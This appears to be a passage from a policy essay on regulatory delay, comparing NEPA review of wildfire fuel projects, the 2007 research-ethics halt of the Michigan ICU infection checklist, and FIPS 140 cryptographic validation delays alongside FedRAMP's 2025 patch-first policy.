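Review therefore takes up less than two-fifths of the 7.2 years that critics of NEPA often quote. According to PERC, opponents sued over about 17.5 percent of the projects that needed full statements, and the burns they challenged took 2.1 years longer to begin than the others. Averaged over all burns with full statements, lawsuits add about 0.4 years, which leaves roughly four years that neither review nor litigation accounts for.

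Some of that time goes to finding money, hiring crews and signing contracts. Burns also have to wait for days dry enough for the fire to spread but calm enough for crews to control it. That wait may be why burns start later than thinning, even though environmental groups object less to burns. Jonathan Wood, a vice president at PERC, told Worcester that the difference had surprised him.

The table also can't show how much time a project would save by moving from a full statement to an exclusion, because agencies write full statements for the largest and most disputed projects, which would probably take longer to start under any rules.

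Suppose, for illustration, that a patch of forest has a 2 percent chance of burning each year. If the crews arrive after 7.2 years, about 14 of every 100 patches will have burned first. If review took no time and nothing else changed, the wait would be 4.5 years and about nine would burn first. Abolishing review would prevent about a third of the losses, and faster hiring and contracting would have to prevent the rest.

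### Causes outside the law

Ruple, Pleune and Heiny, in *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*, attribute more of the delay to the agency's circumstances. Their statistical model used the level of review, the type of activity, the region and the year the project began to predict the time taken for each of about 41,000 Forest Service decisions completed between 2004 and 2020. Together, those factors explained only 25 percent of the variation.

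Full statements usually took longer than assessments, and assessments longer than exclusions. The median was 2.8 years for a full statement and 1.2 years for an assessment, according to *PALS database hits the permitting reform big time* (2022). But the ranges overlapped a good deal, and many exclusions took longer than the median assessment. Ruple and colleagues therefore warn that moving a project to a lighter review may not speed it up, and they recommend more staff and steadier budgets instead. For years, the Forest Service paid for bad fire seasons partly by borrowing from its other programmes, which disrupted planning for fire-prevention work.

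These findings don't refute PERC's. Ruple and colleagues measured the time to reach a decision, whereas PERC measured the time until work began. The 25 percent figure also doesn't mean that outside causes explain the other 75 percent. The model didn't include how controversial a project was, for example. Officials may spend an extra year on a study because they fear a lawsuit, and Ruple and colleagues list that fear among the causes of delay. They examined causes in detail for the three activities with the longest delays (land exchanges, oil projects and forest plans), and thinning and burning may be delayed for different reasons.

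Struthers, Murenbeeld and Williamson (2023), in *Environmental impact assessments not the main barrier to timely forest management*, also studied Forest Service records. The Center for Progressive Reform, which supports strong regulation, quotes their finding that assessments and full statements take about one-fifth of a project's planned implementation time. PERC's shares are higher, at 38 percent for burns and 49 percent for thinning, probably in part because they cover only projects with full statements, while Struthers and colleagues also include the quicker assessments. In both studies, most of the wait happens outside the review.

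The size of the backlog also suggests a shortage of staff and money. In 2022, the Forest Service had 80 million acres that needed treatment and was treating about 2 million a year in the West, so clearing the backlog at that pace would have taken 40 years. According to GAO's *Forest Service* (2026), officials cited both staffing and legal challenges as reasons the agency had missed its timber sale targets.

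Some people who work with the agency still think review is a serious obstacle. Malcolm North, a Forest Service ecologist and forestry professor, told Worcester that PERC's averages matched what he had seen in more than twenty years of working with forest managers. North called NEPA "inverted" and would exempt burning and fuel reduction, but require a review when an agency puts out fires or treats too little land. That would address Huber's complaint that the law requires review of a new action but not of the hazard it would replace.

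### Lawsuits over forest projects

As with other projects under NEPA, forest projects with full environmental impact statements are the most likely to end up in court. PERC found that opponents sued over fewer than 1 percent of the restoration projects approved under categorical exclusions, compared with 17.5 percent of those with full statements. The risk of a lawsuit is also far higher than the national average in parts of the West. According to Downey's testimony, plaintiffs filed 85 percent of the suits against Forest Service projects between 2005 and 2019 in the western states of the Ninth Circuit, and nearly half in two federal districts, one covering Montana and the other eastern California.

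The Breakthrough Institute found that litigation added more than two years to the review process for the forest projects in its 2025 dataset. In nearly one in four rulings on fuel reduction in fire-prone areas, the judge halted the work or cancelled its approval. Three organisations took part in 48 percent of the decisions on wildfire projects, so a few groups' choices strongly affect which projects are delayed.

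The one-in-four figure is a share of rulings, not of projects. If it held for every suit and opponents sued over 17.5 percent of fuel projects with full statements, judges would stop about 4 percent of those projects. The share would be far smaller among excluded projects. But officials plan for the risk on every project. Downey told Congress that the Forest Service admits to writing longer studies than it needs to try to make them "litigation-proof", which takes staff away from the forest.

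Opponents also use laws other than NEPA. A project to protect the water supply of Bozeman, Montana, from wildfire stalled for seven years because a ruling under the Endangered Species Act required the agency to consult again about lynx habitat. Changing NEPA would not have removed that obstacle.

### The Smokey Project

The Breakthrough Institute's 2025 report opens with the Smokey Project, about 7,000 acres of work to reduce wildfire risk in California's Mendocino National Forest. The plan included burning and mechanical thinning on 3,326 acres, commercial thinning on 933 and habitat improvements on 1,678. The Forest Service approved the project in 2012, after writing an environmental assessment and concluding that the work would have no significant impact.

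In September 2013, a Montana group called Conservation Congress sued under NEPA, the Endangered Species Act and a forest management law. It argued that the agency had not properly studied the effects on the northern spotted owl, a threatened species.

In February 2017, the federal trial court found that the Forest Service had broken NEPA by failing to take a hard look at the owl's habitat and to consider a reasonable range of alternatives. The judge ordered the project to stop until the agency supplied more information. The agency did so, and the judge lifted the order in March 2018. Conservation Congress appealed, but the Ninth Circuit ruled for the Forest Service in June 2019.

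The main work had still not begun by late summer 2020, when the August Complex fire burned all the land in the project. The fire burned more than a million acres and was the largest in California's recorded history.

The Breakthrough Institute suggests that the delay from the lawsuit on the owl's behalf probably did more harm to the owl's habitat than any Forest Service work could have, though it concedes that nobody can tell how much the delay contributed to the fire. The project covered less than 1 percent of the area that burned, so it couldn't have prevented the August Complex. It might have saved many of the trees within its own boundaries, but even that is uncertain, because the fire was extreme and any work done in 2013 would have been seven years old.

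The timing also weakens the case against the court. The judge's order lasted about 13 months and ended more than two years before the fire. The agency may have waited for the appeal to end, but another year then passed without work starting, and the Breakthrough Institute doesn't explain why. PERC's averages suggest an ordinary reason, since even excluded thinning projects wait about two years for reasons other than review.

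The trial court also found a legal flaw, which the agency corrected. The Breakthrough Institute's account doesn't show how much the extra study protected the owl, so it leaves unclear whether the correction was worth a halt. Thinning is certain to change the owl's habitat, but a fire that would destroy it may never come.

The same thing happened in California's Klamath National Forest. In 2011, the Forest Service began planning the Pumice Project there to reduce fuel on nearly 10,000 acres. Local groups objected, to protect the same owl. The Antelope Fire burned through the site in 2021, before any work had begun. These two cases show that forests can burn while projects are delayed, but advocates chose them because they burned. A fair count would also include delayed projects where no fire occurred.

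### Exclusions for fuel treatment

Officials have tried for more than twenty years to speed up the review of fuel projects. In December 2002, the Forest Service and the Department of the Interior proposed two categorical exclusions, one for reducing fuels and one for repairing land after a fire. They based the proposal on a review of more than 3,000 earlier projects, according to the *Summary of Public Comment*. For projects that still needed a study, the Healthy Forests Restoration Act of 2003 required the agency to consider only a few alternatives, and just one for some projects near homes.

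The head of the Forest Service told Congress in 2024 that exclusions accounted for 87 percent of the agency's NEPA work. That figure includes routine business such as renewing permits for tour guides, so the share for fuel projects may be quite different.

Using an exclusion can also lead to legal disputes. In *Friends of the Inyo v. United States Forest Service*, the Ninth Circuit held that a whole project had to fit within a single exclusion, so the agency could not combine several to approve it. Larger projects often need thinning, burning and other work on the same land, so the ruling pushed some of them back towards a longer review.

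On August 20, 2026, during a severe fire season, the Department of the Interior announced two more exclusions. They apply to land run by its Bureau of Land Management and cover thinning and timber salvage (the removal of dead and dying trees) on up to 5,000 acres at a time. The department's *Interior Boosts Forest Resilience Through Accelerated Timber Salvage and Thinning Projects* (2026) presents them as a way to reduce wildfire risk and strengthen rural economies. The Forest Service belongs to the Department of Agriculture, so these exclusions don't apply to the national forests.

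### The Fix Our Forests Act

Congress has been considering a broader change, the Fix Our Forests Act, which would widen the exclusions for fuel treatment, speed up other reviews and limit lawsuits. The House has passed it, and the Senate Agriculture Committee approved its own version 18 to 5 in October 2025, according to E&E News' *Senate panel OKs bill to speed forest thinning*. Negotiators from both chambers released an agreed text in early December 2026. It had not become law by December 8, when its sponsors were trying to add it to a year-end funding package, according to Utah Policy's *Curtis, colleagues welcome agreement on Fix Our Forests Act* (2026).

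The 2024 version of the bill would have made judges compare the short- and long-term effects of a project with those of doing nothing. It would also have let a judge send a flawed study back for correction within 180 days while work unaffected by the flaw continued. Under such a rule, the Smokey Project's crews might have started outside the owl's habitat in 2017.

Critics thought that comparison would be hard to combine with wider exclusions. One reader of The Smokey Wire, the forestry blog that carried Downey's 2024 article, pointed out that a judge could weigh the effects only if the agency had studied them, and agencies do no such study for excluded projects.

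The general permitting law of December 2026 already stops judges from halting a project over a NEPA violation alone. The forest bill could still add a good deal, because its 2024 version would have limited lawsuits under any federal law, including cases about endangered species. *Two Permitting Bills Are Better Than One for America's Forests* (Bass, 2026) argued for passing both bills.

### Fire prevention or logging

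The most serious objection to the wider exclusions is that they could let commercial logging pass as fire prevention. A company that earns its money from timber has a reason to cut large, valuable trees rather than the brush and saplings that carry a fire upward, which are worth little. Earlier proposals, including a House farm bill, would have raised the limit for a single exclusion to 10,000 acres, more than the whole Smokey Project.

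The Conversation's *Wildfires are getting worse. Trump's logging plan isn't the best solution* warns that, without public oversight, thinning could shift towards mills and valuable timber and away from the areas with the greatest fire risk. The concern predates the present bill. Testimony to the House Natural Resources Committee in 2007 called exclusions important but misused, because agencies had used a tool meant for things like mowing lawns on smaller versions of major projects.

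Supporters are open about their interest in timber. A letter that Senator John Hickenlooper (2025) published in support of the bill promises to "renew struggling timber economies across the West". Resources for the Future's *Will Increased Timber Harvesting on Federal Lands Reduce Growing Wildfire Hazards?* reports that President Trump's March 2025 order, which told agencies to widen exclusions, had two stated aims, to increase timber supply and to reduce wildfire risk.

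Supporters reply that timber sales help pay for work the government can't otherwise afford. Downey told Congress that several western states had earned, or soon expected to earn, enough from timber on federal land to fund further restoration there. Supporters also argue that small projects achieve little against fires that cover hundreds of thousands of acres, and that waiting harms people too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Support for Passing Fix Our Forests Acts in the 119th Congress* (2026) says that every delay leaves communities exposed. According to Senator Alex Padilla's summary, the main new powers in the Senate bill, as introduced in 2025, would expire after seven years.

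The reply about money is strong because much of the delay comes from a shortage of staff and funds. But it doesn't address the worry about which trees the crews will cut. An acreage limit doesn't address it either, since 500 acres of logging in the wrong place may do more harm than 10,000 acres of careful burning. An exclusion that covered only burning and the removal of small trees near homes would keep most of the safety benefit and give timber companies much less to gain, though it would also raise less money.

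## A hospital infection checklist stopped by research-ethics rules

Unlike NEPA, which applies to a forest project because of its possible effects on the land, US research-ethics rules apply to a hospital project largely because of what its leaders hope to learn from it. In 2007, those rules halted part of a Michigan programme that had sharply reduced a dangerous infection in intensive care, although the programme mainly involved staff taking precautions that the government already recommended.

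### What review boards do

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee, usually at a university or hospital, that must approve research on people before it starts. The US government built the system after a series of scandals. In one of them, the Tuskegee study, government doctors observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis for forty years and left them untreated even after penicillin became available. The board exists because a doctor who is also a researcher has two aims that can conflict, answering the research question and keeping the patient healthy. It checks that the researchers have kept risks low and that participants give informed consent, unless the study qualifies for an exception to consent.

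The federal rules define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Not all research needs the full board's approval. Some types, such as many anonymous surveys, are exempt. For other low-risk studies, a single board member can do an "expedited" review. The board can also waive consent for these studies if asking for it would be impracticable. According to guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), one board can review a study for several institutions.

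### The Michigan project

A central line is a thin tube that doctors insert into a large vein, often to deliver drugs. Bacteria can enter the blood along it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) estimated that these lines caused 80,000 infections and up to 28,000 deaths a year in US intensive care units.

Peter Pronovost, an intensive-care doctor at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, ran the project with Michigan's hospital association and a federal grant. The checklist had five steps:

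1. Wash your hands.
2. Use full sterile barriers, such as a gown and drapes, when inserting the line.
3. Clean the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine.
4. Avoid the vein in the groin if possible.
5. Remove lines that the patient no longer needs.

Staff did not always follow these steps, and sometimes lacked the supplies. Before the project, only 19 percent of the hospitals included chlorhexidine in their central-line kits. The project gave each unit a cart with the necessary supplies, and staff stopped colleagues who skipped a step, except in emergencies. Each team received its own infection count every month.

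The 2006 paper covers 103 units in 67 hospitals. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient has a catheter in place) to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half the units reported no infections in a typical quarter. After adjusting for hospital size and teaching status, Pronovost and his co-authors estimated a reduction of 66 percent.

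The study had no comparison group, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no figures from before the project. The researchers did not observe whether staff followed the steps. The units were introducing other changes at the same time, including a daily goals sheet and a programme to improve safety culture, so the study can't isolate the checklist's effect.

### How much of the fall the checklist caused

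*Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites later studies with comparison groups that suggest the programme worked. In a randomised trial outside Michigan, hospitals that used the programme reduced infections faster than the general trend. Another study compared 95 of the Michigan hospitals with 364 others in the region and found that hospital deaths fell in the Michigan group relative to the others, although deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly.

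England's attempt to copy the project had a less clear result. "Matching Michigan" ran from 2009 to 2011 in more than 200 intensive care units, and the infection rate in adult units fell to 1.48, almost the same as Michigan's. But units still waiting to join improved just as fast as those already taking part. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, also fell at the same rate. The programme may therefore have added little to an improvement already under way.

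Dixon-Woods and her colleagues watched staff at work in 17 of the participating units. One unit transformed its practices, five stepped up what they were already doing and 11 changed little. The English health service had promoted the same precautions since 2007, so there was less left to change than in Michigan. The programme also lacked the frequent meetings and calls that had connected the Michigan teams.

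*The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare* summarises an earlier analysis by Dixon-Woods, which rejected the idea that a "simple checklist" explained Michigan's success. The programme probably prevented many infections, partly through peer pressure and regular reporting of results. This matters for judging the federal intervention, which stopped the reporting.

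### How the data collection stopped

Pronovost applied to the Johns Hopkins review board in September 2003. The board exempted the project under a category for studies of existing records and did not examine it further. After the results appeared in December 2006, someone complained to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that enforces the research rules. The complaint was anonymous, according to The Hospitalist's *SHM to Challenge OHRP's Checklist Ruling*.

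OHRP (2007) told Johns Hopkins in a letter on July 19 that the project was non-exempt research on human subjects, so it had needed a board's approval and either informed consent or a formal waiver. The subjects included staff as well as patients. OHRP asked for a plan to correct the violations by the end of August.

The letter did not order anyone to stop work. But OHRP (2007) noted on November 6 that the hospital association had told its members to suspend all project activities until a review board approved them. Johns Hopkins had told Pronovost to do the same. Both had good reason to be cautious, since OHRP had shut down research at Johns Hopkins before.

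The halt became widely known on December 30, when the surgeon Atul Gawande called it "bizarre and dangerous" in the *New York Times*. He wrote that Johns Hopkins had been forced to halt the Michigan programme and its planned extension to New Jersey and Rhode Island. The government had not banned the checklist itself. The president of the hospital association explained that hospitals could keep any practices that had become part of normal care, according to Hospital Infection Control's *Quest for excellence hits ethical impasse; landmark prevention program shut down* (2008). They had mainly stopped collecting and reporting data. OHRP said in January that any hospital could adopt the checklist if its only purpose was to improve care.

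### What the halt cost

Nobody has measured how many infections the pause in Michigan caused, if any. It lasted at least 100 days, from early November to mid-February. Before the project, the participating units reported 695 infections a year. A two-thirds reduction would leave about 65 over 100 days. If losing the monthly reports had raised that number by a tenth, the pause would have caused about six extra infections.

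The delay to the expansion could have done far more harm. In 2008, Pronovost wanted to take the programme to ten more states but was waiting for the office to say how the rules applied, according to Vida Foubister, writing for the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation. If those states had a fifth of the country's 80,000 annual infections, and the programme would have prevented a quarter of them, each month of waiting would have led to more than 300 avoidable infections. The true number was probably lower, because hospitals in those states could already use the checklist without Pronovost's help, and infection rates may have been falling anyway.

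### The office's case and the critics' replies

The office had strong grounds in the rules for its finding. In their application to the review board, the applicants listed hypotheses to test and wrote that the project would "involve human subjects". They had also ticked the box for human research on the federal grant form. The exemption was plainly the wrong one, because it covered existing records and the hospitals did not begin collecting the project's data until 2004. Johns Hopkins argued that the hospitals were doing quality improvement, the usual term for efforts to make routine care better. OHRP answered that "quality improvement activities can also be research activities".

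The two sides also disagreed about whether the checklist was already proven. Critics said it was, since each step rested on earlier studies and the programme had worked at Johns Hopkins. According to Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan*, the office replied that the Michigan study was meant to find out whether the intervention reduced infections, which "had not previously been proven". Both sides were partly right, because hardly anyone doubted that clean hands prevent infection, but nobody knew whether a programme run through conference calls and twice-yearly meetings could change habits in more than 100 units.

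Most critics focused more on the project's lack of risk than on the definition of research. Pronovost wanted rules based on the danger to patients, and thought that arguing over whether a project was research or quality improvement missed the point. Ezekiel Emanuel, who headed bioethics at the National Institutes of Health, said that the existing provisions for waiving consent fitted the project "like a glove". Christine Cassel, president of the American Board of Internal Medicine, told Foubister that the people who wrote the rules had assumed ordinary care was as good as it could be, so that research could only add risk. In a unit where staff often skip precautions, ordinary care may be more dangerous than a project to improve it.

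Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine in San Francisco, was more worried about smaller projects. He said Johns Hopkins had the resources to handle the paperwork, but he would now advise a trainee on a six-month placement not to attempt a quality study. Foubister also reports that Pronovost said many projects had stalled while hospitals tried to understand the rules.

Some people who disliked the ruling still wanted a check on such projects. Mary Ann Baily of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, warned that a change that improves care in a hospital with good nursing could harm patients in an understaffed one. She thought the people who already oversee a hospital's care were best placed to notice this. Lakshmi Halasyamani, a hospital doctor in Michigan, also wanted someone to assess each project's risks, but without a new bureaucracy for the safest ones.

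The office eventually said that the original study would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent. O'Reilly (2008) reported in *Michigan patient safety study gets HHS approval to resume* that expedited reviews took about six weeks on average, though some took up to a year. Pronovost applied more than five months before the first units began, so a typical review in 2003 might not have delayed the project. Much of the damage came from a classification error that surfaced four years later, when the programme was already running across the state.

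That calculation may be too favorable to the rules, because a single review might not have been enough. The participating hospitals also had to register with the federal government or have their own boards review the project, and some had no board. Under the delay test set out earlier, a project with almost no chance of doing harm justifies very little waiting.

### Measurement as the trigger

Suppose two hospitals adopt the same checklist, and one also joins a study that compares infection rates across hospitals to find out whether the checklist works. Only the hospital in the study may need a review board's approval, although its patients face the same procedure and are arguably safer, since someone would notice if infections rose.

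Review applies when people design a project to produce knowledge for use elsewhere. Counting infections does not by itself make a project research, and OHRP said repeatedly that a hospital may track its own results to improve its care. Pronovost overstated the rule when he said that any attempt to collect data would trigger review, but OHRP had given him some reason to think so. Johns Hopkins had drafted a policy that said evaluating an established programme to improve it was not research on human subjects. OHRP (2007) objected that this was "not always true" and did not explain when it would be false.

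The better a hospital evaluates a safety practice, the more likely the evaluation is to count as research. The Hastings Center's suggested signs of research include assigning patients to treatments at random and bringing in investigators from outside the care team. Those methods help to show whether a practice works. Michigan's original project did not use random assignment, which is partly why it is hard to say how much its checklist achieved. There is still a good reason to review randomised studies, because the study's design, rather than a doctor's judgement, decides how a patient is treated.

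An AI law could create the same problem if it required approval for a controlled trial of a new safeguard but let a developer switch the safeguard on for everyone without measuring the result. Developers who wanted to avoid the approval delay would then have a reason to skip testing whether the safeguard worked.

### The reversal and the rules since

OHRP (2008) closed the Michigan case on February 14. It reasoned that the work was no longer research on human subjects, because the checklist had become standard care in the hospitals and they were sending Johns Hopkins only data that didn't identify patients. The hospitals could therefore resume collecting data without a board's approval. Johns Hopkins had already obtained approval from its own board in January.

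Emanuel said that the office had "essentially" admitted a mistake, and many others saw a reversal. The office never formally withdrew its finding about the original study; it said that the project had "evolved". But the federal grant had ended in September 2005, and the checklist had probably become routine in many units well before the halt. If so, the main change over the winter was in how the hospitals and Johns Hopkins described their work to the office.

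In April 2008, Pronovost asked how the rules would apply to his planned expansion. OHRP replied on July 30 in a letter published as *Indwelling Catheter QI Procedures* (2008). It proposed asking, for each hospital, whether anyone was running the programme for a research purpose or altering it to answer a research question. If not, the rules could apply only to collecting and analysing data, and the hospital could introduce the programme without review.

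The planned study counted as research but did not need board approval. The infection totals did not identify any patient, so they did not involve "human subjects" in the legal sense, and the staff surveys were exempt because they were anonymous. The office said this was consistent with its earlier finding, since the Michigan hospitals had introduced the programme partly to test it, whereas the new hospitals would adopt it because they believed it worked. A later national programme reached 1,071 intensive care units in 44 states, according to *Eliminating Central Line-Associated Bloodstream Infections* (2013).

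The office had promised to consider whether the rules should change. It published guidance on quality improvement, but the legal definition of research stayed the same. In 2015, the government proposed excluding quality improvement activities from the rules. The final revision in January 2017 dropped the proposal and left the boundary between research and quality improvement unresolved, as *Gray Zone Remains Between Clinical Research and Quality Improvement Efforts* (2017) reports. The revision reduced some other burdens, such as repeated reviews of certain continuing studies.

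HHS still publishes the guidance, which is not binding. Under it, a hospital can introduce a proven practice and track the results without review, and planning to publish those results does not make the work research. A hospital that tries an untested practice and collects patient outcomes to learn whether it works may still need a review board's approval.

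## Security patches waiting for cryptographic validation

People could argue for months about the Michigan project's purpose, which determined whether it needed approval. The US rules for encryption software are less open to argument. The government validates one exact version of a product, so any change to the code, even a security fix, creates an unvalidated version. For years, this gave companies that run cloud services for federal agencies a reason to keep using software with known flaws. Since January 2025, the government's cloud-security programme has generally wanted them to install the fix first and seek validation afterwards.

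### What the government validates

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software in a product that handles encryption and related work, such as generating secret keys and checking digital signatures. It is often a library that many programs share, such as OpenSSL, a free library used in many commercial products.

The federal standard for these modules is FIPS 140. In 1995, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a Canadian agency set up a programme to validate modules against it. Before then, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024), each government office had to assess encryption products itself, without standard requirements. A 2002 law requires federal agencies to use validated modules wherever sensitive information needs encryption. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats data encrypted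 by an unvalidated module as "unprotected plaintext".

To get a certificate, a manufacturer pays an accredited private laboratory to test the module. The laboratory sends a report to the programme, whose staff review it, raise questions and issue a certificate, normally valid for five years. Each certificate covers a particular version of the module, tested on particular operating systems if it is software.

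### Why a patch has no certificate

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a validated module, and the manufacturer fixes it by changing a few lines of code. The certificate covers only the old version, so an agency must choose between certified software with a known flaw and corrected software without a certificate. Because other federal rules require agencies to patch their software, the agency may break a rule whichever version it uses.

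NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) "strongly" recommends patching, followed by a quick revalidation, but leaves the decision to each organisation because the validation programme has neither the information nor the authority to make it. A cautious compliance officer who has also read that unvalidated encryption counts as no encryption has an obvious reason to delay the patch.

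NIST has a faster route for security fixes. A laboratory confirms that the manufacturer changed only what was necessary to correct a published flaw, retests the affected parts and runs a reduced set of general tests. The flawed version usually stays validated until NIST accepts the result and validates the fixed version. It then normally loses its validation, unless the manufacturer can show users how to avoid the flaw.

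The faster route also excludes releases that combine the fix with new features, which have to go through a broader update or a full submission. Some customers then wait again. Hurst (2026) points out in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that a company that bought a product with OpenSSL built in may be unable to replace the library itself, so it depends on the seller to release a new version.

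Many cloud providers kept using validated cryptographic software instead of installing security patches that had not yet been validated. SafeLogic's *FedRAMP 20x Makes Cryptography Compliance Process Easier* describes this as what providers had "historically done". Coggill (2025), in *The role of FIPS 140-3 in the latest FedRAMP guidance*, wrote that past restrictions had prevented organisations from applying critical security updates. SafeLogic sells encryption modules and Coggill wrote for Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, so both companies gain from customers' interest in the subject. Neither source gives a count of break-ins, and the harm from the old practice is hard to estimate.

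### The queue

The choice matters because validation is slow. NIST was already reporting a "significant backlog" on its *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2020) page in September 2020, just before it began accepting modules under a new version of the standard, FIPS 140-3. *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, by Corsec, a consultancy that guides companies through validation, puts the government's part of the wait under the new standard at 647 days in October 2023 and 728 in May 2024. Only 19 modules had completed the process when Corsec wrote.

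In June 2024, NIST began issuing interim validations to shorten the queue. A module qualified if a laboratory had fully tested it and submitted the report before January 1, 2024. NIST staff checked that the submission was complete, relied on the laboratory's signed checklist for much of the rest, and issued a certificate for two years instead of five. A manufacturer could get the other three years by submitting a follow-up for review. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, by the testing company atsec, reported that the queue was "much improved" later that year, but that the lighter review gave "reduced assurance". NIST then returned to normal reviews.

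The queue remained long in 2026. According to FedRAMP, the federal cloud-security programme, 285 modules were in review in July and another 234 were in laboratory testing. By the end of November, NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) showed that the number in review had fallen to 181, but its *IUT List* (2026) still showed 226 in laboratories.

These counts are weak evidence of how long a simple patch waits, because NIST lists only full submissions and broader updates, not fixes on the faster route. They do show how long a manufacturer can wait when it combines a fix with other changes. One Amazon module had spent 377 days on the list by June 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, which tracks each module's status. It waited 329 of those days for a review to begin, and the review and the questions that followed took the other 48. Nobody was looking for faults during most of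 T in the delay test, so that time added to the harm from delay without increasing the share of harmful systems that review catches.

The draft NIST guide *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, by Celi, Calis and colleagues, acknowledges that reviewers have struggled to keep up with the number of modules and the speed of software releases. It proposes that laboratories submit their evidence in a standard format that computers can check.

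### The September 2026 deadline

On September 21, 2026, NIST moved all remaining certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, to its "historical" list (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). NIST did not revoke these certificates. NIST's *Validated Modules* explains that agencies may keep using historical modules in existing systems after weighing the risk, but should not include them in new ones.

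An agency can keep using an old module in an old system, but a new system needs a newly validated module, even if the new system would be safer overall. Huber criticised this distinction in 1983. If the replacement module is still awaiting validation, the new system may have to wait.

Agencies softened the deadline in different ways. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *EAC Decision on Request for Interpretation 2026-01* (2026) ruled in June that a voting system with a historical module could not meet the commission's certification standard. But the commission issued temporary guidance on using FIPS 140-2 modules so that certification could continue "without unnecessary delay".

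FedRAMP let cloud providers move to a module with a FIPS 140-3 certificate, keep the historical module, or move early to a FIPS 140-3 module still in the validation queue. Providers that chose either of the last two options had to track the choice as an open vulnerability. FedRAMP added that it "cannot and will not" help providers decide.

### Patch first, validate after

FedRAMP reviews the security of commercial cloud services for federal agencies. Its board approved a policy on cryptographic modules on January 16, 2025. FedRAMP (2025) distinguishes an "update stream", which contains the latest fixes whether or not anyone has validated them, from a "validated module stream", which contains only validated versions even if newer fixes exist. When a provider can't have both a validation certificate and software free of known flaws, FedRAMP generally prefers the update stream.

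Most patches leave the tested cryptography unchanged, so the old certificate is still fairly good evidence about the new version. Software components also depend on each other, so a provider that holds back one module may have to hold back other parts of the operating system, which then miss their own security fixes.

When someone discovers a flaw, the provider must check whether a newer version fixes it and, if so, update promptly where feasible, even if the newer version has no certificate. If the provider can't update yet, it must give agencies a plan for dealing with the flaw. It must also record the name and version of every module it uses. For each unvalidated module, it must record which functions depend on it and what federal data could be affected. FedRAMP allows no exceptions to this reporting. The provider must also keep proof, which independent assessors check, that each updated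 major version went to NIST's programme within six months of release.

The six-month limit applies to submission, not approval, which is sensible because a provider can't control NIST's queue. But the policy sets no deadline for approval, so an unvalidated version can stay in use for much longer than six months.

FedRAMP also recognises that the flawed but validated version is sometimes safer, for example when the provider's other protections already block the flaw. If the flaw is in a feature that the provider has switched off, installing new code may add risk while removing almost none. The provider is supposed to weigh how damaging a failure would be, how mature the software is and how closely the new version follows the validated one. But this exception appears only in the explanatory part of the policy, not in the binding rule on newly discovered flaws. A separate binding rule does call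 for providers to consider these other protections when they choose their default stream.

### A flaw, day by day

Suppose a cloud company stores benefit claims for a federal agency and uses version 4.1 of a validated cryptographic module. A newly discovered flaw lets attackers steal the module's secret keys. The manufacturer fixes the flaw in version 4.1.1 and changes nothing else.

| Day | Old practice | 2025 policy |
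|---|---|---|
| 0 | The manufacturer announces the flaw and releases 4.1.1 | The same |
| 1 | The company sees that the certificate covers only 4.1 and keeps it | The company confirms that 4.1.1 removes the flaw and starts testing it |
| 3 | The company still runs 4.1 | The company installs 4.1.1 and records it as unvalidated |
| 7 | Attackers start using the flaw and can steal the keys | Attackers try the flaw and fail |
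| 30 | The manufacturer sends 4.1.1 to a laboratory | The same |
| 60 | The laboratory reports to NIST | The same |
| 120 | NIST validates 4.1.1 and removes 4.1 from the certificate | The same, and the company updates its records |
| 122 | The company installs 4.1.1 | The company has nothing left to install |

Under the old practice, the company runs flawed software for 122 days, and attackers are using the flaw for 115 of them. Under the 2025 policy, it runs flawed software for three days and unvalidated software for 117.

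The difference grows if the manufacturer fixes the flaw only in a new major version, 5.0. The company would need proof that 5.0 had gone to NIST by about day 180. If NIST then took 377 days, as long as the Amazon module had spent on the list, the certificate would arrive around day 557. A company that insisted on validated software would run the flawed version for more than 18 months.

### What validation catches

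Under the new policy, some faults will reach federal systems before anyone independent has looked for them. Encryption faults are unusually hard for users to notice. A module that generates predictable keys still encrypts and decrypts files correctly, so it appears to work until an attacker guesses a key. Laboratories compare a module's output with known correct answers and check that it tests itself when it starts and can erase its keys. For hardware at the higher security levels, they also test resistance to physical tampering.

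If version 4.1.1 in the example had broken the way the module generates keys, the benefit claims would have been poorly protected for up to 117 days. The old practice would have avoided this. A manufacturer working quickly under pressure may be more likely to make such a mistake. FedRAMP reduces the risk by encouraging manufacturers to use NIST's automated system for testing algorithms, which can check every release once set up. These tests still compare results with known answers, but the wider review comes later.

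A certificate is also weaker protection than many buyers assume. It doesn't show that the surrounding product uses the module correctly, and NIST doesn't assess whether the supplier is trustworthy. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), an article on a technical blog, lists validated modules that had serious flaws. One flaw, in a YubiKey, a small device for secure logins, came from the self-tests the standard requires. Even so, the article calls validation a sensible minimum for buyers and credits the programme with driving out a generation of worthless encryption products.

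These limits support FedRAMP's general preference. Attackers can exploit a published flaw, whereas the patch might not introduce a fault, and a reviewer could miss one if it did. The preference is harder to justify when the new code does something that nobody has ever tested.

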